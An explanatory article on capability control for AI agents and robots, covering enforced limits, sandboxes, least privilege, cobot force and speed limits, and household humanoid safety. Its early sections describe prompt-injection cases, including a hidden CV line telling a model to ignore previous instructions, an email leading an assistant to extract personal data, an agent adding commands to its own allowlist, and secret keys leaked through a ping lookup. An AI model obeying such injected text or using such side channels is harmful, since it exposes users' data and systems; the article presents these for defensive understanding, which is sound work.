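# Limiting what AI systems and robots can physically or digitally do, as a safety measure

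## What it means to limit a machine's body, actions or interface

Designers can reduce the harm an AI system or robot could do by limiting its capabilities. For example, a household robot might have weak motors, or an AI office assistant might be able to read a calendar but not send mail. AI safety researchers call this capability control and distinguish it from alignment, the effort to give a system good aims. A limit can work even if the system has bad aims or an outsider has tricked it, because the system is unable to carry out the harmful act. The same limit also prevents some useful acts, so designers have to judge whether the protection is worth the lost work.

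The judgement became more pressing once companies began to sell agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, with little or no human involvement between steps. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A chatbot that misunderstood the request in the same way would only have written an unhelpful reply.

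### Embodiment, action space and interface

Embodiment is the physical form through which a system acts, including its mass, strength, speed, reach and sensors. A robot vacuum cleaner has a limited embodiment. It is light and slow, so it only bumps a person's foot when it runs into it. Halving a robot's mass halves its kinetic energy, but halving its speed cuts that energy to a quarter, because kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed.

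A system's action space is the set of actions it is able to take, whether or not it should take them. An assistant that holds the password to a company's bank account has payments in its action space even if nobody wants it to pay for anything. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an everyday limit on actions, in which a customer service worker can grant refunds only up to an amount that the employer's software sets. The employer expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker, and it caps refunds to keep the loss small when they do.

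A system's interface is the set of channels through which it receives information and affects the world, such as tools, network connections and text output. Aeroplane mode limits a phone's interface, since the processor and apps stay the same but the phone can't send or receive messages. Some researchers have proposed a far stricter limit for advanced AI, an "oracle" that can act only by answering questions.

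Action space and interface overlap, since closing a channel removes every action that depended on it. But an action can also be blocked while the channel stays open, as when an assistant is connected to a mail server but lacks permission to send email. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists an agent's permissions to interact with tools, users and systems separately from its access to the tools themselves.

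### Enforced limits, instructions, training and approval

Suppose the cheesecake shopper wants to spend no more than $50. The shopper could give the assistant a payment card with a $50 ceiling. This is an enforced limit, which hardware or software outside the model imposes, so it holds whatever the model does. The shopper could instead write "spend no more than $50" in the request. This is an instructed limit, which exists only as a statement to the model, and the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

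A software limit counts as enforced only if the agent cannot change it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent called Amp that kept a list of commands it could run without asking, in a settings file it could edit. An attacker who got Amp to read the right text could make it add malicious commands to the list, and those commands would then run on the developer's machine. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing such files.

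Training a model to behave well is a different approach, because it changes what the model tends to do without limiting what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a guarantee such as "we trained it never to do X" holds only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. An attacker who can retry may still get past a check that works 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63%. Training is still very valuable. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it relies on outside controls for the rest.

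Software can also hold an action until a person approves it. The hold can be as firm as any enforced limit, but the protection depends on the person's attention. Shavit and colleagues worried that users who face many requests would have to decide each one quickly and without enough context, until approval became a "rubber stamp". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), an industry security project's list of risks, includes cases in which an agent's confident, polished explanations led human operators to approve harmful actions. People also switch approval off. In one attack that Christodorescu and colleagues examined, a malicious ticket in a project-tracking system made the code editor Cursor leak credentials, but only where the developer had disabled the confirmation step or turned on a mode that skips most confirmations.

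### Prompt injection and sandboxes

That attack was a case of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the agent follows. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate's CV includes a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model reads this line with the rest of the CV and may follow it.

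David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how these models work. Programmers largely stopped a similar attack on databases by marking a visitor's input as data, so the database engine never runs it as a command. A language model has no such marking. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, and they can filter out known phrases, but an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness.

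The attacks have also grown more plausible. OpenAI reproduces one from 2025, an email that looks like a routine office message about a restructuring. Partway down, it says the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing against ChatGPT, the attack worked half the time. Security researchers call this figure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants.

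David C points out that a successful attack can do as much damage as an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. An agent with no payment tool cannot make a fraudulent payment, even if a malicious email fools it. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. A company would not let a random stranger use its internal tools, so an agent should not have access to them while it is reading a stranger's email.

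A sandbox applies this kind of restriction to a whole program. It is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains the mechanism plainly. Its simplest design gives each running program two numbers: a base, which is the lowest memory address the program may use, and a bound, which is how many locations it may use from there. Hardware checks every memory request against both numbers. The program cannot change them, because only a supervising program, running with a special privilege bit switched on, can load new ones. Applying similar controls to disks and data connections produces a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer.

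Such a check only compares numbers, so persuasion does not work on it. Sandboxes still fail because of flaws in their code or openings that operators leave in them. Shavit and colleagues doubted that the sandboxes available when they wrote could contain highly capable agents.

### Two older ideas: safe design first, and least privilege

Engineers ranked these kinds of protection long before language models existed. ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order, which is the same in the 2010 edition and the draft second edition (ISO, 2025). The designer starts with inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard through features of the machine itself, such as less force, less mass, lower speed, or a gap between moving parts too narrow for a finger to enter. If that is impracticable or insufficient, the designer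 adds guards and protective devices. Warnings, manuals and training recommendations come last, for the remaining risk, and ISO forbids using them as a substitute for the earlier steps.

The order reflects experience that features built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas guards fail or workers bypass them, and people do not always follow instructions. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003) already contained this reasoning in almost the same words. The ranking applies fairly well to software. Withholding a tool from an agent resembles safe design, a filter or an approval step resembles a guard, and a sentence in the prompt resembles a warning label. The comparison is loose in one respect, because a prompt, unlike a warning label, is written for the machine rather than a person.

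Least privilege comes from computer security. It is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, and it requires every program and user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general problem of controlling access to information with an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the whole passenger list, so a police request for that list has to go to a manager.

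Saltzer and Schroeder's companion principle is that systems should start by allowing no access and then add permissions, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. A user soon complains if an administrator forgets to grant a permission, whereas a system with a missing prohibition keeps working, and perhaps nobody notices the mistake until an intruder finds it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to the programs it was designed for. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. The permissions an agent needs depend on what the user has just asked for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers track their work). The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs nothing else in the user's account. If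 the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. A person or a program has to work out the new set, possibly while hostile text is already in the agent's memory. The set has to be wide enough for the task to succeed but narrow enough not to leave room for an attack.

### When a limit pays

Those failed tasks are part of the capability cost, the useful work lost because of a limit. It can take the form of tasks failed, time, money, or tasks that people never attempt because they know the system cannot do them. A limit pays when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the value of the work it loses. In symbols, it pays when

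(h₀ − h₁) × d > N × v × (c₀ − c₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the expected numbers of harmful incidents without and with the limit, d is the average damage per incident, N is the number of tasks, v is the value of a completed task, and c₀ and c₁ are the shares of tasks completed without and with the limit.

In an invented example, a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month, each worth $5 when completed. A limit lowers the completion rate from 84% to 77% and reduces harmful incidents, which cost $2,000 each, from ten a month to one.

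| Invented example, per month | Without the limit | With the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 8,400 | 7,700 | −700 |
| Value of completed work | $42,000 | $38,500 | −$3,500 |
| Harmful incidents | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Cost of harm | $20,000 | $2,000 | −$18,000 |
| Work minus harm | $22,000 | $36,500 | +$14,500 |

The limit costs $3,500 in lost work but prevents $18,000 of harm, for a net gain of $14,500. It would stop being worthwhile if the damage per incident fell below about $389 or the completion rate with the limit fell below 48%.

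Such precise figures are rarely available in practice. Companies can count failed tasks but not the incidents they prevented. Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. A one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of a $10 million loss adds $10,000 a month to the expected harm, yet a company could run the system for years without the loss occurring. ISO warns designers that a record free of accidents does not establish that the risk is low.

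Some authorities set priorities instead of weighing safety against lost work. ISO tells designers to consider a machine's safety first, then its ability to do its job, its usability and its cost, in that order. The Australian guidance, as quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, asks organisations to put "risk containment over efficiency gains" until evaluation methods and standards mature. This approach is a sensible stopgap when the data are poor, but deciding how much work to give up for a small gain in safety still requires some version of that weighing.

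The sum also includes everybody's gains and losses, but the person choosing the system may not care about all of them. Suppose that in the invented example all the harm falls on outsiders, such as people whose private data leaks. The user then counts only the completed work, worth $42,000 a month with the unlimited system and $38,500 with the limited one, and prefers the unlimited system by $3,500 a month. The user would prefer the limited system only if they bore more than about 19% of the harm. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it.

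The benefit of a limit shrinks as users move to systems without it. When half of the work in the example moves to a rival's unlimited system with the same incident rate, the gain from the limit drops from $14,500 to $7,250, and when all of it moves the gain is zero. If the rival is less careful and its system causes 20 incidents on the same volume of work, everyone taken together is worse off than with no limit once about 42% of the work has moved. Estimating how many users would leave requires a model of competition.

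Users can also keep using the machine but bypass the limit. ISO asks designers to consider the incentive to defeat a safeguard that slows production or prevents a task. This implies that if a limit greatly reduces what a machine can do, people may bypass it and lose the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

### Three complications

A restricted system can still cause harm through the actions it is allowed to take. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that may not take some action itself but can email a person and persuade them to do it. Christodorescu and colleagues report a case involving Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent put a secret key inside the name of the machine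 to ping. The computer has to look up that name first, and the lookup request can carry the key to a server that an attacker controls. Estimates of how much harm a restriction prevents therefore have to account for attackers who switch to another route when the obvious one is blocked.

A limit can also make people careless. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce "false confidence in the system as a whole." They were writing for designers, but office staff might also stop checking an agent's work because they have heard it runs in a sandbox. In the invented example, if carelessness pushed incidents back up from one to six, the saving would shrink from $18,000 to $8,000. The limit would still be worth its cost at six incidents, but not at nine.

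Finally, a limit sometimes improves performance. Saltzer and Schroeder note that least privilege reduces the number of possible interactions among programs, and with it the chance of unintended ones. Similarly, an agent that chooses among five tools has fewer ways to pick the wrong one than an agent that chooses among fifty. Saltzer and Schroeder gave no measurements, and removing tools must eventually hurt performance, since an agent with no tools completes nothing. A designer who assumes without testing that a limit will lower the completion rate may therefore reject one that would not.

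## Robot arms held to safe force and speed

Most industrial robot arms work inside a cage because they are heavy and fast enough to injure anyone they hit. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have developed collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people and need no fence. A typical cobot is a light arm with rounded edges, sensors that detect contact, and a controller that limits its speed and force.

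The values for those limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 to supplement ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. ISO moved most of the specification into part 2 of ISO 10218 in 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits did not change. The 2025 edition, which BSI publishes in Britain as *Robotics* (2025), drops the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can validate only an application as collaborative, meaning the arm together with its program, the objects it handles and the equipment around it.

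An arm can run without a fence in two main ways. Power and force limiting lets the arm touch people but keeps the force and pressure of any collision below a threshold for the body part it might hit. Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm move fast while nobody is near, and slows or stops it before a person can reach it. In the ISO 12100 order of preference, a light arm counts as safe design and a stop triggered by a sensor counts as a protective device.

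### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

Force limiting requires converting a tolerable force into a speed. ISO/TS 15066 does this with a simple collision model, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. In the model, an arm with effective mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a stationary body part with effective mass m_H. The flesh between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. Effective mass is the part of the arm's or body's mass that takes part in the collision.

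The flesh compresses until the arm and the body part move at the same speed. Total momentum does not change, so that shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that moment from the kinetic energy before contact leaves

½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The spring holds this energy. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two amounts equal and solving for v gives

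v = F / √(μk)

If F is the maximum force allowed on the body part, v is the maximum speed at which the arm may hit it. The specification defines the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the total mass of the arm's moving parts, plus the payload. The model leaves out any force from the motors after contact, so a real cobot also has to detect the collision and react.

An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an m_R of 10 kg. *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) takes the chest values from the specification's tables: an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre. Over a contact area of 1 cm², that limit allows a force of 240 newtons, roughly the weight of 24 kg. The reduced mass μ is 8 kg, so the speed limit is 240 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.54 m/s.

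A hand is a harder case because the arm may press it against a table. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) treats such a hand as immovable, so μ equals m_R. The specification permits 140 newtons if the hand stays trapped and 280 newtons if the contact is brief.

| Contact, with m_R = 10 kg | Effective mass of body part | Stiffness | Permitted force | Speed limit |
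|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 240 N | 0.54 m/s |
| Hand against a table, brief contact | Treated as immovable | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
| Hand trapped against a table | Treated as immovable | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The formula can also be used to judge when a lighter arm is worth having. Cutting m_R from 10 kg to 1 kg would raise the chest limit from 0.54 to about 1.5 m/s, while adding a 5 kg payload to the 10 kg arm would lower it to 0.46 m/s. For a very heavy arm, the chest limit levels off near 0.24 m/s because a person who is free to move gets pushed away. For a trapped hand, the speed limit keeps falling toward zero as the arm gets heavier.

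### Testing the formula on real arms

In 2020, Svarny and colleagues checked the formula against more than 400 measured impacts for each of two cobots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa. Each arm moved downward at 0.20 to 0.40 m/s onto a force gauge with a spring and padding that imitated the back of a hand. The force varied by more than 100% depending on where in the workspace the arm struck, even though the specification gives one speed for the whole workspace. The force was lower at points farther from the robot's base and at greater heights. The formula overestimated the force in some places, which would slow production needlessly, and underestimated it in others, which could hurt somebody.

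They then fitted an equation that predicts force from speed, height and distance from the base, using 27 combinations of the three for each arm. On other combinations, it never underestimated the force by more than about 9%, so an installer could add 10% to each prediction and pick a speed for each location. But the equation holds only for the robot, software settings and task that the installer measured.

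The speeds vary because a bent arm and an outstretched arm present different effective masses to whatever they hit, and half the moving mass is only a rough average. Zanella and colleagues found that this average usually gives a lower speed than a calculation based on the arm's posture, but it can give a dangerously high one in postures where the true effective mass is larger. They also criticise the specification because, for trapped body parts, it lowers the permitted force but keeps a finite body mass in the formula, as if the person could still move away. They correct this by treating the trapped part as immovable, which is how the hand figures above were calculated.

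### Experiments on volunteers

The force limits are pain thresholds, so they are cautious, because pain normally begins before injury. In one of the underlying studies, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. They pressed slowly, so the study measured pain from squeezing rather than from blows. The specification doubles the limits for contacts shorter than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

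Accounts differ on how much of the specification is based on such tests. Zanella and colleagues trace its thresholds to the Mainz study and to earlier recommendations by German accident insurers. In *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write that the limits and stiffness values came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects.

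Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg, ran its own studies on more than 100 people between 2015 and 2019. The researchers swung a pendulum with an effective weight of about 6.5 or 16.5 kg into volunteers, and pinched them with an algometer, an instrument that presses with a measured force. They used a small aluminium block for semi-sharp contacts and a foam disc 30 mm across for blunt ones. The resulting limit for brief impacts is 250 newtons for the back of the hand, close to the specification's 280, but only 110 newtons for the breastbone. Using the breastbone limit in the chest example lowers the speed limit from 0.54 to about 0.25 m/s.

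This is a serious discrepancy for anyone who relies on the chest value. The new limits also have weaknesses. The volunteers were of working age, and the researchers considered impacts to the neck muscle too dangerous to test, so they estimated that limit from someone else's data. The limits are set at the 75th percentile of the measured forces, so a sensitive person could feel pain below them. DGUV (2022), the German accident insurers' association that funded the research, considers limits from its studies ready for use in assessing cobots, but ISO kept the old limits in 2025.

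Other researchers started from injury rather than pain, using measures from car crash tests. One, the Head Injury Criterion, raises the head's acceleration to the power of 2.5. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, points out that two earlier groups entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. That mistake multiplies the score by about 300, which would make a mild bump look deadly. Haddadin and colleagues published a correction in 2007. Even with the right units, crash measures predict bruises poorly. Zanella and colleagues note that the data behind injury thresholds come mostly from dead bodies, dummies and accident reconstructions, and that reliable thresholds for mild injury barely exist.

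This work concerns forces, pain and injury thresholds, but none of it compares injuries among workers beside arms with and without the limits. A factory would need that comparison to calculate how much harm the limits prevent. The case for the limits rests on physics and pain tests, and it is strongest for blunt contact with body parts that researchers have tested.

### Slowing down only when somebody is near

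Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact between a person and a moving arm, so designers don't have to work out how much force a person can tolerate. In many factories a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to the workspace, stops the arm as soon as somebody crosses it. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a more gradual arrangement with three zones. The arm runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows when they enter the middle one and stops when they enter the inner one.

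The stopping distance must cover how far both the person and the arm move between detection and standstill. In their 2019 experiment, Svarny and colleagues used an arm that moved at up to 1 m/s, took 0.1 seconds to react and needed another 0.43 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 m in those 0.53 seconds. The arm travels 0.10 m while it reacts and about 0.22 m while it brakes, so the total is 1.17 m. (They calculated the braking distance from the arm's average speed. The specification's more cautious method uses the top speed, which would bring the total to about 1.38 m.) A system that measures only the distance from the robot's base must add the arm's 0.8 m reach, so a worker would stop the arm from almost two metres away.

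Better tracking lets robot arms work closer to people. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), an arm can keep moving while a person is about 0.2 m away if software continuously measures the person's position and calculates where the person and the arm could move next.

Svarny and colleagues also combined the two methods. A depth camera tracked the operator's upper body while the arm repeated a simple task 20 times under each of several arrangements. The best arrangement ran the arm at full speed until any tracked body part came within 1.33 m, then slowed it to 0.42 m/s, and stopped it only if the operator's head came within 0.60 m. They chose 0.42 m/s to stay below their arm's limit of 0.50 m/s for hitting the chest. That speed is reasonable for a bump to the chest, but it is nearly three times the limit for a hand trapped under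 the same arm, so a factory would first have to make sure the arm could not trap a hand. The camera was also not certified for safety use.

Separation monitoring barely slows the arm while the workspace is empty, but it fails if the sensor misses a person. Force limiting still works in that case, but it slows the arm even when nobody is nearby.

### What the limits cost

The slowdown can be large. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) reports that cobots usually move at less than 0.25 m/s, while a human arm can reach 1.5 m/s. A slow arm on an assembly line also delays whoever does the next step.

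Much of the loss comes from uncertainty about whom the arm might hit and where. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Emika Panda, a much lighter arm than the one in the table above. When they calculated the effective mass for each posture and assumed no risk of trapping, the average limit was 2.2 m/s for contact with a hand and 1.5 m/s for the chest, but only 0.22 m/s for the face. An installer who cannot tell which body part is at risk has to assume the face. If the installer also uses the standard mass estimate instead of calculating the mass for each posture, the limit for every contact drops to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if trapping is possible. These are calculated speeds rather than measurements of factory output, but they suggest that reliably identifying body parts could let some arms move more than ten times faster without exceeding the thresholds.

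Measuring collision forces can recover some of the lost speed more cheaply. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests on an arm that the formula restricted to 0.16 m/s. Measured forces stayed within the limits at 0.2 to 0.3 m/s, depending on the arm's position and settings, and at 0.4 m/s in one configuration. Ignoring acceleration, a half-metre movement takes 3.1 seconds at 0.16 m/s and 1.25 seconds at 0.4 m/s. But padding or a touch-sensitive skin adds hardware, and someone has to repeat the measurements when the task changes.

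Slowdowns also make production hard to schedule. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) identifies safety-related downtime as a major source of variation in a robot's cycle time, because the downtime depends on how often people walk past.

Even a slow arm can be an improvement for a workshop that can't use a caged one. A caged arm is faster, but a small workshop may lack the money or space for one, and many jobs need a person within reach. Zanella and colleagues cite research in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people alone.

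The 2025 edition also gives manufacturers a reason to build weak arms. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, Part 1 of ISO 10218 now has a separate class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their control systems face lower reliability requirements. The automation company IDEC says the class depends on the arm's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. Most industrial robots remain in the stricter class.

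### Why a gentle arm can still cut

A force limit protects people only if the force spreads over enough skin. In DGUV (2019), the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area, which keeps the pressure constant, and levels off once the area is large enough for a separate force limit to apply.

If the tip of a blade touches the chest over one square millimetre, the pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre allows only 2.4 newtons of force, about the weight of a large apple. The formula would then restrict the 10 kg arm to about 5 mm per second, too slow for almost any useful work. The calculation also understates the danger of a blade, because its spring model describes flesh being compressed, not cut.

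Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who asks whether a "wimpy" robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Under the 2025 rules, that depends on the whole task. An installer might fit a guard over the blade, keep people away while it is exposed, or put the arm back behind a fence. The same applies to objects the arm carries. BSI's edition gives the example of a small hot metal bolt, which is more dangerous than a large box of paper tissues.

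### When a learned model drives the arm

Most cobots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. A learned model could choose new ones from camera images or spoken requests, and some of its choices will be mistakes, but a limit enforced by the arm's safety controller still holds. For example, the UR10e in the 2020 impact tests was set to limit its tool speed to 0.75 m/s, its tool force to 120 newtons and its stopping distance to 0.3 m, so its tool would not reach 2 m/s even if a model commanded that speed.

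Someone still has to work out the right speed cap for each job and enter it. Where that arm could trap a hand, the formula gives only 0.13 m/s, so a model could keep the arm below 0.75 m/s and still break someone's finger.

Researchers have developed finer controls for the same purpose. A safety filter checks each command from the model and, if it would break the limit, replaces it with the nearest command that wouldn't. Another method, an energy tank, gives the controller a fixed energy budget and cuts off its action when the budget runs out. Zanella and colleagues cite a study in which a learning robot completed its task under such a budget. The budget has to be small to protect anyone. In the worked example, a trapped hand can safely absorb only about 0.13 joules, and a budget far above the safe level never takes effect. An arm can also release a seemingly safe amount of energy too quickly,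 so some designs limit power as well.

Engineers validate an application with a known program and known objects, but a learned model may produce actions or use objects that they did not test. None of these controls solves that problem. Picking up a screwdriver changes the contact area, and lifting a heavy casting changes m_R. Either change can make the speed limit invalid even if the arm stays within it. For now, the safest arrangement is probably to restrict which objects and tools the arm can reach, and to test it with the most hazardous ones. ISO 10218-2 excludes consumer products, so it does not cover humanoid robots sold for household use.

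### The Model Hardware Standard

In 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robot arms. Each device gets a software driver that translates simple commands to read or set a value into instructions for the machine. The driver also produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and what safety limits "will be enforced". The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as examples.

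The standard can therefore carry the kind of limits that ISO sets, but it does not appear to set them. Anthropic's announcement contains no thresholds for force, pressure or speed near people, and no reference to ISO 10218. Users supply much of the device information by writing it in ordinary language or answering an agent's questions, so a wrong entry could give the agent the wrong limit. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the driver or the arm's own controller would reject a forbidden command, or whether the limit is only an instruction that the agent reads in a file.

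That distinction matters because the agent does not supervise every movement. It can write a script that runs a whole sequence on the devices without further reasoning. Claude aligned a laser with a single command this way. Anthropic says Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to it that foam in the samples, not a software bug, had caused some errors.

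Universal Robots plans to support the standard, and Doosan Robotics is testing it with its arms. The sensible approach is to leave the certified safety controller in charge of force and speed, and have the agent use the reference file to plan movements within the controller's limits. Developers will face separate rules in Europe if they want an AI system to perform the safety function itself, for instance by deciding whether a person is so close that the arm must slow down. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation begins to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027.

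## Light and soft humanoid robots for the home

A factory can measure how hard its robot arm hits before anyone works beside it, but nobody does that in a customer's home, where a robot moves from room to room among children, pets and visitors. The company 1X has tried to solve this by making its household humanoid, NEO, light and soft. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists the robot's height as 5'6" (about 167 cm) and its weight as 66 lb (30 kg). Most rivals are much heavier. *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*, a heise online article about an earlier test version, lists Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 at 57 kg and Figure AI's Figure 02 at 70 kg.

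1X says NEO can lift 154 lb (70 kg), more than twice its own weight, and carry 55 lb (25 kg). The design therefore limits mass and stiffness much more than strength. 1X is the only source for these figures and for NEO's speeds, gear ratios and forces.

### How the body softens a collision

In many robots, a small, fast motor drives each joint through gears that slow the motion and multiply the torque, or turning force. The gears also make the joint hard to push back. Suppose somebody pushes a joint so that it turns at speed ω. With a gear ratio of N to 1, the motor has to spin at Nω. If the spinning part of the motor has moment of inertia J, which measures its resistance to changes in rotation, its kinetic energy is

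½ J (Nω)² = ½ (N²J) ω²

The person is therefore pushing against N² times the motor's real inertia. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) gives gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the robot's hands and says 100:1 and 200:1 are common elsewhere. The last column of the table uses 1X's figure of 3.5 newton-metres for the peak torque at the base of the thumb.

| Gear ratio | Motor inertia felt at the joint | Motor torque needed for 3.5 Nm at the joint |
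|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 25 J | 0.70 Nm |
| 15:1 | 225 J | 0.23 Nm |
| 100:1 | 10,000 J | 0.035 Nm |
| 200:1 | 40,000 J | 0.018 Nm |

These numbers ignore friction and assume the same motor in every row. In practice, the difference is smaller because a joint with low gearing needs a stronger motor, which usually has a heavier spinning part. The design therefore depends heavily on the motors. According to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025), 1X claims to have "the highest-torque density motors on earth", meaning motors that produce the most torque for their size or weight.

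Engineers call a joint backdrivable if an outside push can move it. 1X's videos show the fingers of its NEO robot giving way when someone slaps them, hits them with a hammer or shuts them in a drawer. A stiff finger would exert more force on whatever it hit.

The motors that move the fingers sit in the forearm and pull on tendons that run through the wrist, much as human forearm muscles do. This keeps the moving end of the arm light. A motor halfway along the forearm adds a quarter as much inertia about the elbow as the same motor at the wrist, because inertia grows with the square of the distance.

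A soft 3D polymer lattice covers the robot's whole body. It reduces the force of a collision by making the robot stop over a longer distance. For example, part of an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 1 m/s carries 1 joule of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 2 mm takes an average force of 500 newtons, while stopping it within 20 mm takes 50 newtons. 1X also covers the joints so that a finger cannot get caught in them.

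1X claims that NEO scores below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, which is used in car-crash tests. For a steady acceleration of *a* times gravity lasting T seconds, the score is T × a^2.5, so 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds. American car-safety rules allow up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man. But 1X's specification does not state which part of the robot hit the head, how fast it was moving or who did the test. Little could be inferred about a falling robot from a good score for a swinging arm, and the criterion does not measure crushed fingers or eye injuries. Before buyers could rely on the number, an outside laboratory would need to repeat the test at stated speeds and include falls.

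### Strength and speed remain high

Low weight limits some of the forces a robot can exert. NEO cannot lean on anything with more than its own weight, about 290 newtons, whereas a 70 kg robot could lean with almost 690. But 290 newtons is twice what ISO's specification for robot arms permits on a trapped hand. When NEO squeezes something between its arms, only its motors and software limit the force.

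Its speed is more worrying. 1X lists a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a top running speed of 6.2 m/s and a hand speed of 8.0 m/s. A 30 kg robot has about 29 joules of kinetic energy at a walk and about 575 at a full run. The specification lists no lower speed for use near people, although 1X may well set one in software.

The robot's top speed has also nearly doubled from one version to the next, while its mass has stayed at 30 kg. The earlier version that heise online described ran at no more than 12 km/h, or 3.3 m/s. At the higher speed on the product page, the robot has about three and a half times as much kinetic energy.

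As with factory arms, the danger also depends on what the robot is holding. 1X says NEO's new hands can pour tea from a kettle, and boiling water would be just as dangerous spilled by NEO as by a rigid robot.

### Why cutting the power does not make it safe

In an emergency, a factory can cut the power to a robot arm, and the arm's brakes hold it in place. A humanoid stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power goes off. Backdrivable joints could make this worse, because they have little friction to keep the knees from folding.

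It is safer for the robot to sit or kneel before it shuts down, but this requires its power, sensors and balance software to keep working when something has gone wrong. Designers therefore have to assume that the robot will sometimes fall on somebody, and the danger depends heavily on its mass and height.

The energy released in a fall is mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the distance its centre of mass drops. The table assumes a drop of 0.8 m, which is about right for a robot of NEO's height that falls flat.

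| Robot | Mass | Energy when walking at 1.4 m/s | Energy released in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 kg | 29 J | 235 J |
| Optimus Gen 2 | 57 kg | 56 J | 447 J |
| Figure 02 | 70 kg | 69 J | 549 J |

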